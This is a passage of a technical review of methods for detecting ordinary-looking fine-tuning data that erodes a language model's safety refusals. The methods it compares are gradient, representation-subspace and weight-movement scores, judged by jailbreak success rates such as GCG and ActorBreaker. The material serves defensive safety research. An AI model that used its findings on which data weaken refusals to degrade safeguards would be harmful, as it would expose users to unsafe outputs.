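Gradient similarity is a form of data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular output. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find a few openly harmful examples hidden in a large file. First, Llama Guard scans the file and flags fewer than 200 candidates. People check these and discard the false alarms. The confirmed harmful examples become the anchors, and the method ranks the remaining examples by how closely their gradients match those of the anchors.

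Pan and colleagues tested this on 41,573 ordinary conversations mixed with either 97 or 65 unsafe examples and a similar number of refusals. The unsafe examples made up about 0.2% of the data. The paper gives the share as below 0.025%, which looks like a tenfold error. They report that their method beat existing detectors by up to 7.5% on a measure of how well a ranking finds rare items, and that models retrained on the filtered data were safer.

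The method depends on the classifier finding at least some of the harmful examples. A file with no harmful content would have no confirmed examples to use as anchors, so this version could not detect benign degradation.

### Filtering a million examples by gradient

In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied gradient filtering to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They changed the earlier method in several ways:

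- They used the whole text of each example instead of the first 10 tokens of the answer.
- They replaced the 10 harmful anchors with 43,469 unsafe answers, which they sorted into clusters. The score compares each example with the clusters instead of one overall average.
- They dropped the safe anchors.
- They calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and compressed the results, which made it practical to process the whole collection.

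They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned four models on the rest. The table gives the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful prompt and adjusts the string to make the model more likely to comply.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
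| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Without a random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Without the 20% rated worst by a language model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Without 20%, by the method of He and colleagues | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| Without 20%, by the method of Reddy and colleagues | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The new filter gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. For Qwen3 1.7B, the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The filter also reduced the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points.

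The filtering barely reduced the models' usefulness. Across six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine, no model's score fell by more than one point compared with training on all of Tulu 3. The models also refused harmless prompts about as often as before, so they did not become safer simply by refusing more of everything.

The filter worked without safe anchors, which is surprising given how badly the one-sided gradient score did in the earlier experiments. The new method differs in so many other ways that the comparison cannot show whether safe anchors are unnecessary. Their absence may explain why the filter removed 39.4% and 41.0% of the examples in two subsets designed for safety training, about twice the share it removed overall. One removed example was a refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. Such a refusal has much the same subject as the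 unsafe anchors, and the score does not correct for this by subtracting similarity to safe examples.

Tulu 3 is also a developer's general training collection, much broader than most customers' files. Removing a fifth of it leaves more than 750,000 examples, whereas a customer with 50 examples would have 40 left.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can link training data to harmful behaviour on a different subject. Earlier researchers had found that models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a fine-tuned version of Mistral, 86.5% of the time a random insecure-code example had a gradient closer to those harmful answers than a random secure-code example did. For Qwen, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These gradients came from models already trained on the insecure code, and a provider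 screening a request would not have such a model.

### A direction found in the customer's data

Other methods look for a direction in representation space that separates harmful from safe examples. The earliest of these, SAFT, finds the direction without an anchor set. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) assume that harmful examples are a minority of the file and that their representations lie further from the average than those of the safe examples.

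The method subtracts the file's average representation from each example's representation, then finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. An example with centred representation r scores (r · v)², so examples far from the average along v score high, whichever side they are on. The method can also average this score over several directions. It removes every example that scores above a threshold, which Choi and colleagues set using 100 labelled examples.

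The filtering method was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, with files of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. With 25% harmful data, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 39.9% of test questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 28.8% after fine-tuning on the filtered data. Removing the same number of examples at random reduced the rate only to 37.9%. Usefulness, measured by how closely the model's answers to harmless questions matched reference answers, hardly changed (0.506 without filtering and 0.512 with it).

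When 30% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a perfect filter that removed every example labelled harmful still left the model giving harmful answers 32.0% of the time, compared with 29.6% for SAFT. Removing openly harmful examples was therefore not enough, and some examples labelled harmless may also have contributed to the harmful answers.

SAFT's assumption makes it a poor fit for benign degradation. If a file contains only recipes and computer code, the direction of greatest variation might separate the recipes from the code. An anchor set avoids this problem because it defines the harmful direction before the customer's file arrives.

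### The layer most closely tied to refusals

Representations differ from layer to layer, and some layers affect refusals more than others. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) proposes a method, LARF, that first finds the layer with the strongest effect. It uses harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, such as questions about how to "kill time". LARF makes one layer's weights 10% or 20% larger, then smaller by the same amount, and counts the refusals each time. The bigger the difference between the two counts, the more that layer affects refusals. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and the 18th in Qwen2.5 7B.

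LARF then averages that layer's representations of harmful prompts with harmful answers, and does the same for those prompts with refusals. The score of an example with representation r is

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe),

where r_unsafe and r_safe are the two averages. This is the two-sided comparison again, applied to representations instead of gradients.

In the selection tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples at a time. Llama 3.1 answered 3.5% of harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark before training. The rate was 18.5% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, 39.0% after the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and 0% after the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. Across three models, two datasets and three sets of harmful prompts, LARF's selection did the most damage, or tied for the most, in 16 of 18 comparisons with four alternatives. In the other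 two, the most damaging selection came from GradSafe, an older gradient method designed to detect harmful prompts.

Effects were much smaller in the removal tests, in which Li and colleagues filtered training data on coding, medical questions and maths. They then measured answers to DirectHarm4, a set of prompts chosen to be hard for fine-tuned models to refuse. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

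| Training data | Model | Random filtering | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 3 | 28.00 | 22.00 |
| Code | Llama 3.1 | 14.50 | 10.25 |
| Code | Qwen2.5 | 37.50 | 31.50 |
| Medical | Llama 3 | 29.25 | 28.75 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 | 11.00 | 10.25 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5 | 25.75 | 20.50 |
| Maths | Llama 3 | 18.75 | 18.00 |
| Maths | Llama 3.1 | 14.50 | 14.50 |

The benefit ranged from 0 to 6 points, and task performance stayed within 0.7 points of random filtering. A score can therefore be very good at finding damaging examples without making the remaining data safe. Some of the damage may come from the many examples with middling scores, which the filter leaves in place.

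*SEAL* (2024), one of the alternatives in these tests, learns a ranking instead of calculating similarity from a formula. It trains a ranker to weight each customer example, with the aim that a model fine-tuned on the weighted data still has low error on a separate set of safe examples. The safe set has a similar purpose to an anchor set, but the ranker has to be trained for each model and dataset.

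In the selection tests, the examples that *SEAL* ranked as riskiest did less damage than LARF's in all 18 comparisons. The removal results were closer, and *SEAL* gave a lower attack success rate for Llama 3 on medical data (27.75% against 28.75%). These figures come from LARF's developers, who may have tuned their own method more carefully.

### A direction for compliance

Two unrelated methods published in mid-2026 are both called DataShield. In June, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked in *DataShield: Safety-degrading Data Filtering* what benign fine-tuning changes inside a model. The model might stop recognising harmful prompts, or it might still recognise them but become more willing to answer.

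To separate these, they calculated two directions in Llama 3 8B. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other separates harmful answers from refusals to the same prompts, which makes it a direction for compliance:

v = average representation of harmful answers − average representation of refusals.

In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles, so the model could represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. After benign fine-tuning, the representations of harmful and harmless prompts were still clearly separate, but those of the harmful prompts had moved much further towards compliance. This could explain why harmless data can weaken refusals, because almost every example in an ordinary training file shows the model doing what it was asked.

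Zhang and colleagues score each customer example by how much it shifts the model's representations along v. They choose the layer with the highest value of

variation between the two groups / total variation,

measured along v, where the two groups are harmful answers and refusals. The ratio is close to 1 if the layer separates them cleanly. This replaces LARF's procedure of changing each layer's weights and counting refusals.

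The direction is closely related to the earlier two-sided scores, because the dot product of a representation with v equals its dot product with the average harmful answer minus its dot product with the average refusal. However, this method calculates v by averaging over all the tokens in the anchors' answers, whereas LARF uses only the last token. It also omits the division by the vectors' lengths that a cosine includes.

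Zhang and colleagues report that the score separated high-risk from low-risk subsets of Alpaca and Dolly for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They found that open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken safety.

### Subspaces from three models

In the second DataShield paper, *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (July 2026) argue that unsafe behaviour can take several directions and that a single average hides them. Suppose one unsafe anchor has the representation (1, 0, 0) and another has (0, 1, 0), so their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A customer's example at (1, 0, 0) matches the first anchor exactly, but its cosine similarity with the average is only 0.71.

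Wu and colleagues therefore use a subspace, which is the set of all points that a few chosen directions can reach. In the example, the two anchors define a plane that contains the customer's example. The actual method uses 100 harmful prompts, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal. For each type of answer, it finds the 16 directions that best account for the anchors' representations. Each representation combines the three layers that most strongly affect refusals.

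Let h be the representation of a customer's example and U a matrix whose columns are the directions of one subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The alignment of h with the subspace is

φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖².

UUᵀh is the projection of h onto the subspace, meaning the part of h that lies within it. The result is 1 if h lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The score for one model is

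s = φ(h, U_unsafe) − φ(h, U_safe).

In two dimensions, let the unsafe subspace be the horizontal axis, the safe subspace the vertical axis, and h = (4, 3). The squared length of h is 16 + 9 = 25. Its projection onto the unsafe subspace is (4, 0), so its alignment with that subspace is 16/25 = 0.64. Its projection onto the safe subspace is (0, 3), so its alignment there is 9/25 = 0.36. The score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is positive, so the example is closer to the unsafe side.

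The method repeats this with three source models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and averages the results:

risk = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3.

If the other two models gave 0.10 and −0.08, the risk would be (0.28 + 0.10 − 0.08)/3 = 0.10. Each model has its own subspaces, so the method doesn't need to compare one model's representations with another's.

Squaring the projection removes its sign, so the points (4, 3) and (−4, −3) get the same score even though they lie in opposite directions. Their cosines with an average vector would have opposite signs.

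### How well removal by subspace works

Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned four models they had not used for scoring: Phi-3 medium, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared their filter with several others that also removed 20%. The table gives averages over the four models and two datasets, calculated from their results. The attack success rate is also averaged over two benchmarks, HEx-PHI and HarmBench. Usefulness is a win rate on general instructions, where higher is better.

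| Filter | Attack success rate (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 48.0 | 68.1 |
| Random 20% | 42.4 | 66.5 |
| *SEAL* | 29.7 | 65.7 |
| He and colleagues | 29.6 | 65.4 |
| Li and colleagues (LARF) | 24.9 | 66.2 |
| SOT | 23.7 | 66.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 15.1 | 67.7 |

The strongest competitor was SOT, a 2026 method that weights each example so that the dataset as a whole moves closer to safe examples and further from harmful ones. The subspace filter's average was 8.6 points lower than SOT's. The abstract gives the improvement as 14.6%, which matches neither this difference nor the relative reduction of about 36%.

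The older methods may have been at a disadvantage because their scores also came from models other than the one being fine-tuned. In a separate test on Dolly, Wu and colleagues computed those scores with the target model instead. SOT's average improved from 24.6% to 20.4%, still above the subspace filter's 14.2%. For Phi-3 medium, the two methods were nearly equal on HEx-PHI, at 19.8% and 19.1%.

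The usefulness results are encouraging but oddly uniform. Compared with no removal, the subspace filter lowered usefulness by 0.4 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset and by 0.5 in the other. Separate training runs usually vary more than that, and the table includes no measure of spread.

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of calculating the score. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in per cent, after removing 20% of Dolly.

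| Score | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 medium | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 34.6 | 64.5 | 31.2 |
| Similarity to unsafe anchors only | 37.8 | 54.3 | 37.2 |
| Dissimilarity to safe anchors only | 26.2 | 42.7 | 29.4 |
| Difference, using average vectors | 19.3 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
| Difference, using subspaces | 7.6 | 19.1 | 5.5 |

Filtering only by similarity to unsafe anchors left two of the three models less safe than no filtering. This result is consistent with the failure of the one-sided gradient score and is the clearest evidence from a removal test that safe anchors help.

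Subspaces beat average vectors by 9 to 13 points, but the reason is less certain. All the figures in the average-vector row match LARF's results in the main comparison, on both benchmarks. If that row is LARF, the two methods also differ in how many layers and source models they use, which could explain some of the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that adding source models generally reduced the attack success rate, although adding a fourth made almost no difference.

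A variation of the method keeps every example but ignores the riskiest parts of the answers during training. It divides answers into short segments and looks for sudden rises in the unsafe-minus-safe score, because a model's representation of a harmless phrase can still carry traces of a harmful one before it. Ignoring the riskiest 20% of segments gave an average attack success rate of 14.9% and usefulness of 67.2%, which was about as effective as removing whole examples. This variation could be the better choice for a customer with a small file, because no example is lost entirely.

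### Movement of the weights

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (May 2026) scores examples by the direction in which they would move a model's weights. It first trains two altered versions of a base model, one on harmful data and one to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of each version gives a danger direction and a safety direction. As a check, the researchers moved the base model's weights along each direction, and its answers became less safe along the danger direction and safer along the safety direction, as expected.

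To score a customer's example, the method calculates the change in weights from one training step on it. It makes this calculation for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each part m of the model that LoRA changes, let uₘ be the change scaled to length 1, and let dₘ and sₘ be the danger and safety directions, also scaled to length 1. The score is

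risk = Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ).

If one part of a model had uₘ = (0.6, 0.8), dₘ = (1, 0) and sₘ = (0, 1), it would contribute 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is negative because the step moves the weights more towards safety than danger.

This method resembles the two-sided gradient score, since a single training step follows the gradient. But gradient methods compare an example with the first step that a harmful example would cause, while this method compares it with the total change after a full run of harmful training. The researchers say the score can rank a whole dataset, not only pick out its extremes. That would suit a provider, because most examples in a typical file are unlikely to be extreme.

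They also tracked Qwen3 8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, but safety did not fall at the same pace. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved from 0 to about 6 units along the danger direction, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed.

A provider therefore cannot predict the damage just by adding up the scores of a customer's examples. This result, like the theory of Springer and colleagues, suggests that the damage also depends on how long training lasts.

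## Why the similarity measures disagree

Hsiung and colleagues' measure and the two-sided anchor scores both compare a customer's file with nearly the same reference examples, which are harmful prompts answered with refusals. Hsiung and colleagues treat closeness to these examples as a sign that the file is more likely to erase the base model's refusals, while the two-sided scores treat it as lowering the risk. A provider that ran both on a file full of refusals could therefore get a warning from the first and a clean result from the second.

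### Similar subject or similar answer

The scores disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first indicating whether the subject is harmful and the second whether the answer complies. A safe anchor might be (5, −1) and a harmful anchor (5, 1). The table gives the scores for four invented customer examples.

| Customer's example | Cosine with safe anchor | Cosine with harmful anchor | Harmful minus safe |
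|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): same subject, neutral answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| (1, −1): same subject, refuses | 0.83 | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| (1, 1): same subject, complies | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1): unrelated subject, complies | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Hsiung and colleagues measure risk by similarity to the safe anchor alone, which mostly reflects subject matter. The last example is the least risky by this measure but the most risky by the two-sided score, which cancels out the shared subject matter.

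Several results suggest that when the customer's data change, closeness to refusals helps protect the model's safety. Filtering only by dissimilarity to safe anchors made all three of Wu and colleagues' models safer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also tested a one-sided version of its score, which ranked Dolly examples only by how little they moved the weights towards safety. Qwen3 8B answered 27.1% of harmful prompts after training on the highest-risk group and 6.2% after training on the lowest-risk group.

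Hsiung and colleagues' own defence results support the same conclusion. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca almost certainly moved its average closer to the safety-training data, so by their score the risk should have risen. Instead, when the base model had been trained on 5,000 high-similarity safety examples, the attack success rate after fine-tuning fell from 44.67% to 27.67%.

### Explanations for the conflict

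The measures most likely disagree because the experiments changed different things. Hsiung and colleagues changed the safety training and kept the customer's data fixed, while the anchor score experiments changed the customer's data and kept the base model fixed. Both results could be right. Safety training that closely resembles a customer's task might produce fragile refusals, while adding refusals to that customer's file might still help preserve them. Nobody appears to have tested this by changing both the safety training and the customer's data.

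The reference models also differ. Hsiung and colleagues calculated similarity with a model without safety training, which might represent a refusal mainly by its subject and wording. He and colleagues used the safety-trained model itself. No one has directly compared the two choices for this conflict, but there is indirect evidence that the choice matters. When *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* calculated its score from a less sensitive version of Qwen3 8B, the attack success rate for the highest-risk group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, which means the score had become worse at finding damaging examples.

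Averaging could also contribute to the disagreement, because Hsiung and colleagues average similarity over the customer's whole file, while He and colleagues' representation method finds the examples nearest to each anchor. A file could have a low average but contain a few very close matches. This explanation is also untested.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* provides more evidence on whether scores for single examples can predict the effect of a larger dataset. It used several scores to divide the same data into five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the attack success rate for the highest-risk group minus the rate for the lowest, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model trained on the supposedly safest group had the higher attack success rate.

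| Score | Qwen3 8B, Dolly | Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, representations | −16.0 | 6.2 | 23.3 | −22.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| He and colleagues, gradients | −12.2 | −3.5 | 39.6 | 6.4 | 10.5 | −0.7 |
| Outlier score | 27.5 | −22.9 | −4.7 | 38.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| LARF | 83.1 | 11.8 | 50.2 | 59.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
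| Reward model | 54.4 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 54.4 | 44.4 | 18.2 |
| Movement of the weights | 68.7 | 47.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 44.9 | 29.8 |

The four older similarity and outlier scores each gave the wrong order at least twice. They therefore disagree even with the same examples, base models and test prompts, so differences between experiments cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The comparison probably makes the paper's own method, in the last row, look better than it is. In some settings, scores from the starting checkpoint that seemed most sensitive did not predict the damage consistently, so the researchers used another checkpoint. They also changed He and colleagues' gradient score to subtract similarity to two safe sets instead of one, which gives refusals more weight.

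The reward model, a separate model that rates how safe a text is, uses no anchors, yet it ranked the two extreme groups correctly in all six settings. Some damaging examples in these "benign" datasets may therefore look somewhat unsafe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes no keyword filtering like that of He and colleagues.

### Tight clusters and outliers

Researchers also disagree about whether the most damaging harmless data are very similar to each other or unusual. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by the similarity of their representations in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of list-format questions did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning it on the 100 examples nearest to harmful anchors. For a cluster from Dolly, the figure was 16.3%. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

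Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to such uniform data. But they chose a cluster of lists after He and colleagues had linked lists to damage, and they report no comparison with an equally tight cluster in another format. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of similarity within the cluster from the effect of the list format.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that outliers in harmless datasets can be especially damaging. In their account, safety training leaves safe examples well within the range that the model handles safely and harmful examples outside it. Some examples that look harmless may also lie outside that range and push the weights towards unsafe behaviour. Their score is based on the size of an example's gradient, so it measures how strongly the example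 would change the model, not what the example resembles.

The two findings are compatible because a group of examples can be similar to each other and still be unusual for the model. Both could also produce large changes to the weights. If n gradients each have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is c, their sum has length

√(n + n(n − 1)c).

For 100 gradients, the length is 10 if they are unrelated (c = 0) and about 71 if c = 0.5. A tight cluster can therefore move the weights about seven times as far as a varied group, even if no single example has a large gradient. A varied group of outliers could move the weights as far if each gradient were about seven times as long.

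This calculation describes a single step and ignores the step's direction, which determines whether it damages safety. Nobody appears to have compared clusters and outliers directly. The outlier score also gave mixed results in the table above, ranging from 38.4 points in the right direction to 22.9 points in the wrong direction.

### Format, length and answer style

He et al. did the most to test whether format explains their results. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of any kind. Rewriting only the answers in random examples as lists raised the rate to 55.5%.

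The rewriting test is the most informative because it kept the subject of each example the same. It shows that format itself can cause damage, so a score that detects lists may be detecting a real risk. Training on lists may cause damage by making the model more likely to begin an answer with "1." than with an apology.

Format is only a partial explanation. The examples nearest to harmful anchors were all lists, but they gave a rate of 71.0%, compared with 39.4% for random lists. Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite, with their list cluster doing more damage than the examples nearest to harmful anchors. He and colleagues found their random lists by searching the instructions for keywords, so those lists may have been more varied than the cluster.

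A test on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, suggests that the representation score relies on format. These problems have much the same format, so the score cannot use format to tell them apart, and it ranked them backwards. The 100 examples nearest to harmful anchors led to a rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the furthest 100. The gradient score still ranked them correctly, with 53.4% for the nearest 100 and 19.4% for the furthest.

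Answer length can distort gradient scores in a different way. Models usually make larger errors on the first word of an answer and, for short answers, on the marker that ends it. A long answer spreads these errors over many words, so short answers tend to have larger gradients. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that without scaling the weight changes to the same magnitude, answers in the highest-risk group averaged only 12 tokens, and the gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points.

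Short answers were not more dangerous in themselves. When the researchers ranked examples by length alone, the group with the shortest answers, averaging 3 tokens, had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.82%. Like He and colleagues, Guan and colleagues had to correct for the bias toward short answers. They did so by adding a term for answer length to their first score.

The examples that Reddy and colleagues' filter removed from Tulu 3 were clearly shorter than the remaining examples in only six of 11 large subsets, so the filter was not simply selecting short answers. It disproportionately removed direct answers, simple coding tasks and failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that this is only a correlation.

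Hsiung and colleagues report no controls for format or length. They tested whether Llama 2 had probably seen the damaging Alpaca and Dolly examples during its original training, and found little evidence that it had. Prior exposure is therefore a less likely cause of the damage, but the test does not show whether their similarity score tracks harm, subject or style.

### Predictions for four invented datasets

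The table applies each idea to four invented customer files. The ratings are reasoning from how the scores work, not experimental results.

| Customer's file | Similarity to safety-training data | Two-sided anchor score | Tightness of cluster | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of health tips | Low to medium risk | High | High | Low |
| A company's refusal scripts | High | Low | High | Low |
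| Security training notes | High | Depends on the answers | Medium | Medium |
| Chat summaries | Low | Medium | Medium | Unclear |

The health tips are in list format, which often puts examples near harmful anchors, and they are very similar to each other. But they are ordinary text that the model should already predict well, so their outlier score may be low. The experiments with lists suggest that the high ratings are more trustworthy here.

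The measures disagree most sharply about the refusal scripts, which might tell customers that the company cannot refund opened products or discuss another person's account. The scripts' wording resembles safety-training data, but training on them pushes the model towards refusing. The defence results suggest that real refusals of harmful requests would help preserve safety. Refusals of ordinary requests might instead make the model less useful, and none of these scores measures that effect.

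The security notes might explain how criminals write fraudulent emails and how staff can recognise them. The subject alone could make the notes look like safety-training data. The two-sided score should cancel out much of that similarity, but notes that describe an attack in detail could still resemble harmful answers.

When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on the chat summaries in SAMSum without an added defence, every model became much less safe. The summaries have little in common with refusals, so their similarity to safety-training data should be low, which would wrongly suggest that they are safe to fine-tune on.

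### An experiment that could settle the conflict

A decisive experiment would vary the safety training and the customer's data separately. Researchers could train two versions of a base model, one with safety data close to a chosen subject, such as medicines, and one with safety data far from it. The two safety datasets would need to be equally large and diverse, and the two models would need to be equally safe before fine-tuning.

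The researchers could then write eight customer files about that subject. The answers in each file would either comply or refuse, appear as lists or paragraphs, and cover one narrow topic or many, with one file for each combination. All the files would have the same number of examples and similar answer lengths. Before training, they would calculate every score for every file.

Fine-tuning both models on all eight files, with five runs of each, would take 80 runs. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, safety training took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning on 100 examples took about three minutes. At that speed, safety training for both models and all 80 fine-tuning runs would take about 24 hours, plus time for testing.

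If the refusing files did more damage than the complying ones, especially to the model with similar safety data, Hsiung and colleagues' theory would apply to customer data as well as to safety training. If the refusing files did less damage to both models, but the model with similar safety data still lost more safety overall, Hsiung and colleagues would be right about which model is more vulnerable, and the other account would be right about which files do more damage. If the damage differed more between lists and paragraphs than between refusing and complying files, that would suggest format matters more than either account allows.

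## How far the risk depends on the base model

A provider with several base models could score a customer's file once and use that score for all of them. This works if the risk depends only on the data. If it depends on the combination of model and dataset, the provider needs a separate score for each base model.

The two claims are easier to compare as parts of a sum:

loss of safety = data(D) + model(M) + pair(M, D).

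The first term is the damage that dataset D does on average across base models. The second is how fragile base model M is on average across datasets. The third, the pair term, is whatever those averages miss. If the pair term is small, one score ranks datasets correctly for every model. Some models may still be more fragile than others, but they will be more fragile for every customer, so the provider could recommend the sturdiest model to everyone. Choosing a base model separately for each request, as Hsiung and colleagues propose, helps only if the pair term is large.

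### Four datasets on four base models

Wu and colleagues tested their filter on Alpaca, Dolly, CodeAlpaca (programming tasks) and MathInstruct (maths problems with worked answers). As a control, they fine-tuned four base models on each dataset after removing a random 20% of the examples. The table gives the resulting attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in per cent.

| Training data | Phi-3 medium | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
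|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 59.1 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 22.1 |
| Dolly | 61.8 | 27.2 | 42.3 | 22.7 |
| CodeAlpaca | 48.2 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 31.3 |
| MathInstruct | 2.7 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

All three terms appear in the results. Every model was much safer after fine-tuning on MathInstruct than on the other datasets, so the data matter. The base model matters too, because after Dolly, Phi-3 answered almost three times as many harmful prompts as Gemma 3. The pair term appears in the CodeAlpaca row. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 ended about 14 points safer after CodeAlpaca than after Dolly, but Gemma 3 ended 8.6 points less safe. A score that rated Dolly riskier than CodeAlpaca would be wrong for two of the four models.

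These are the rates after fine-tuning only, so some of the gap between Phi-3 and Gemma 3 may have existed before it. But starting rates cannot explain the reversal on CodeAlpaca, because each of those comparisons involves a single model.

### Scores borrowed from another model

The main test of the first claim is whether a score calculated with one model protects another. Wu and colleagues' own filter, which averages scores from three source models, worked on four models that had no part in the scoring. They also ran LARF, the earlier layer-based method, with scores from different models. The table averages the HEx-PHI results over the same four base models, fine-tuned on Dolly. (The paper does not name the dataset for the Mistral and Qwen2.5 rows, but the figures closely follow its Dolly results.)

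| Examples removed | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4 |
| Random 20% | 38.5 |
| LARF, scores from Mistral 7B | 28.0 |
| LARF, scores from Qwen2.5 7B | 24.9 |
| LARF, scores from the model being fine-tuned | 17.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, scores from three other models | 10.6 |

Compared with random removal, LARF reduced the rate by 21.3 points when it used scores from the model being fine-tuned. The reduction was 13.6 points with scores from Qwen2.5 and 10.5 with scores from Mistral, roughly two-thirds and half as large. For Gemma 3, Mistral's scores were no better than random removal, with a rate of 23.4% compared with 22.7%.

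The last row is weaker evidence that risk is a property of the data, because the method also differs from LARF in other ways. Adding source models generally helped, but going from three to four reduced the average rate only from 13.38% to 13.08%. Wu and colleagues suggest that averaging several models may cancel out each one's quirks, but averaging also reduces ordinary noise.

The scoring models' rankings matched mostly at the extremes. Judging by the published overlap ratios, any two models shared about 68% of the examples in their riskiest fifth of Alpaca and about 59% for Dolly, compared with 20% for random selections. Across the full rankings, however, the average correlation was only 0.08 for Alpaca and 0.22 for Dolly, so the order of the remaining examples barely matched. This weak correlation matters less for a filter, which uses only the top of the ranking, than for a screen that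 rates a whole file.

The types of task that scored as riskiest also varied with the base model. In Dolly, Mistral's riskiest examples included more information extraction, while Gemma 2's included more summarisation. A customer with a file of summaries could get a worse score just because the provider used Gemma 2 to calculate it.

Wu and colleagues' main results come from two general instruction datasets, and the filter was less effective on code. Compared with random removal, it lowered the rate by 17 to 43 points on Dolly but by only 8 to 13 on CodeAlpaca. On Dolly, it also reduced the rate for two much larger models, from 52.1% to 32.7% for Llama 3 70B and from 19.3% to 9.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. Both belong to the same families as two of the source models, so this tests the effect of size more than transfer to an unfamiliar model. Wu and colleagues leave multilingual, legal, medical and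 financial data for future work.

### Safety training and the fragility of a model

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, give the broadest evidence that the same data affects base models differently. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on two cleaned collections of ordinary conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of parameters. They then tested the resulting 235 versions in 11 categories of harm. Llama's safety stayed comparatively stable, and Qwen became slightly safer. Gemma's safety declined the most steeply, and Mistral's results varied the most.

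The order roughly matches what the developers disclose about safety training. Meta filtered unsafe material from Llama's original training data and then trained the model in two stages to refuse unsafe prompts. Qwen's developers included safety among their criteria for later training data. Google considered safety when selecting Gemma's data but does not describe any specific safety training, and Mistral's developers say their model has no moderation mechanism. Because the four models differ in many other ways, comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Hsiung and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they varied only the safety data. They found that models with more safety examples usually stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless files.

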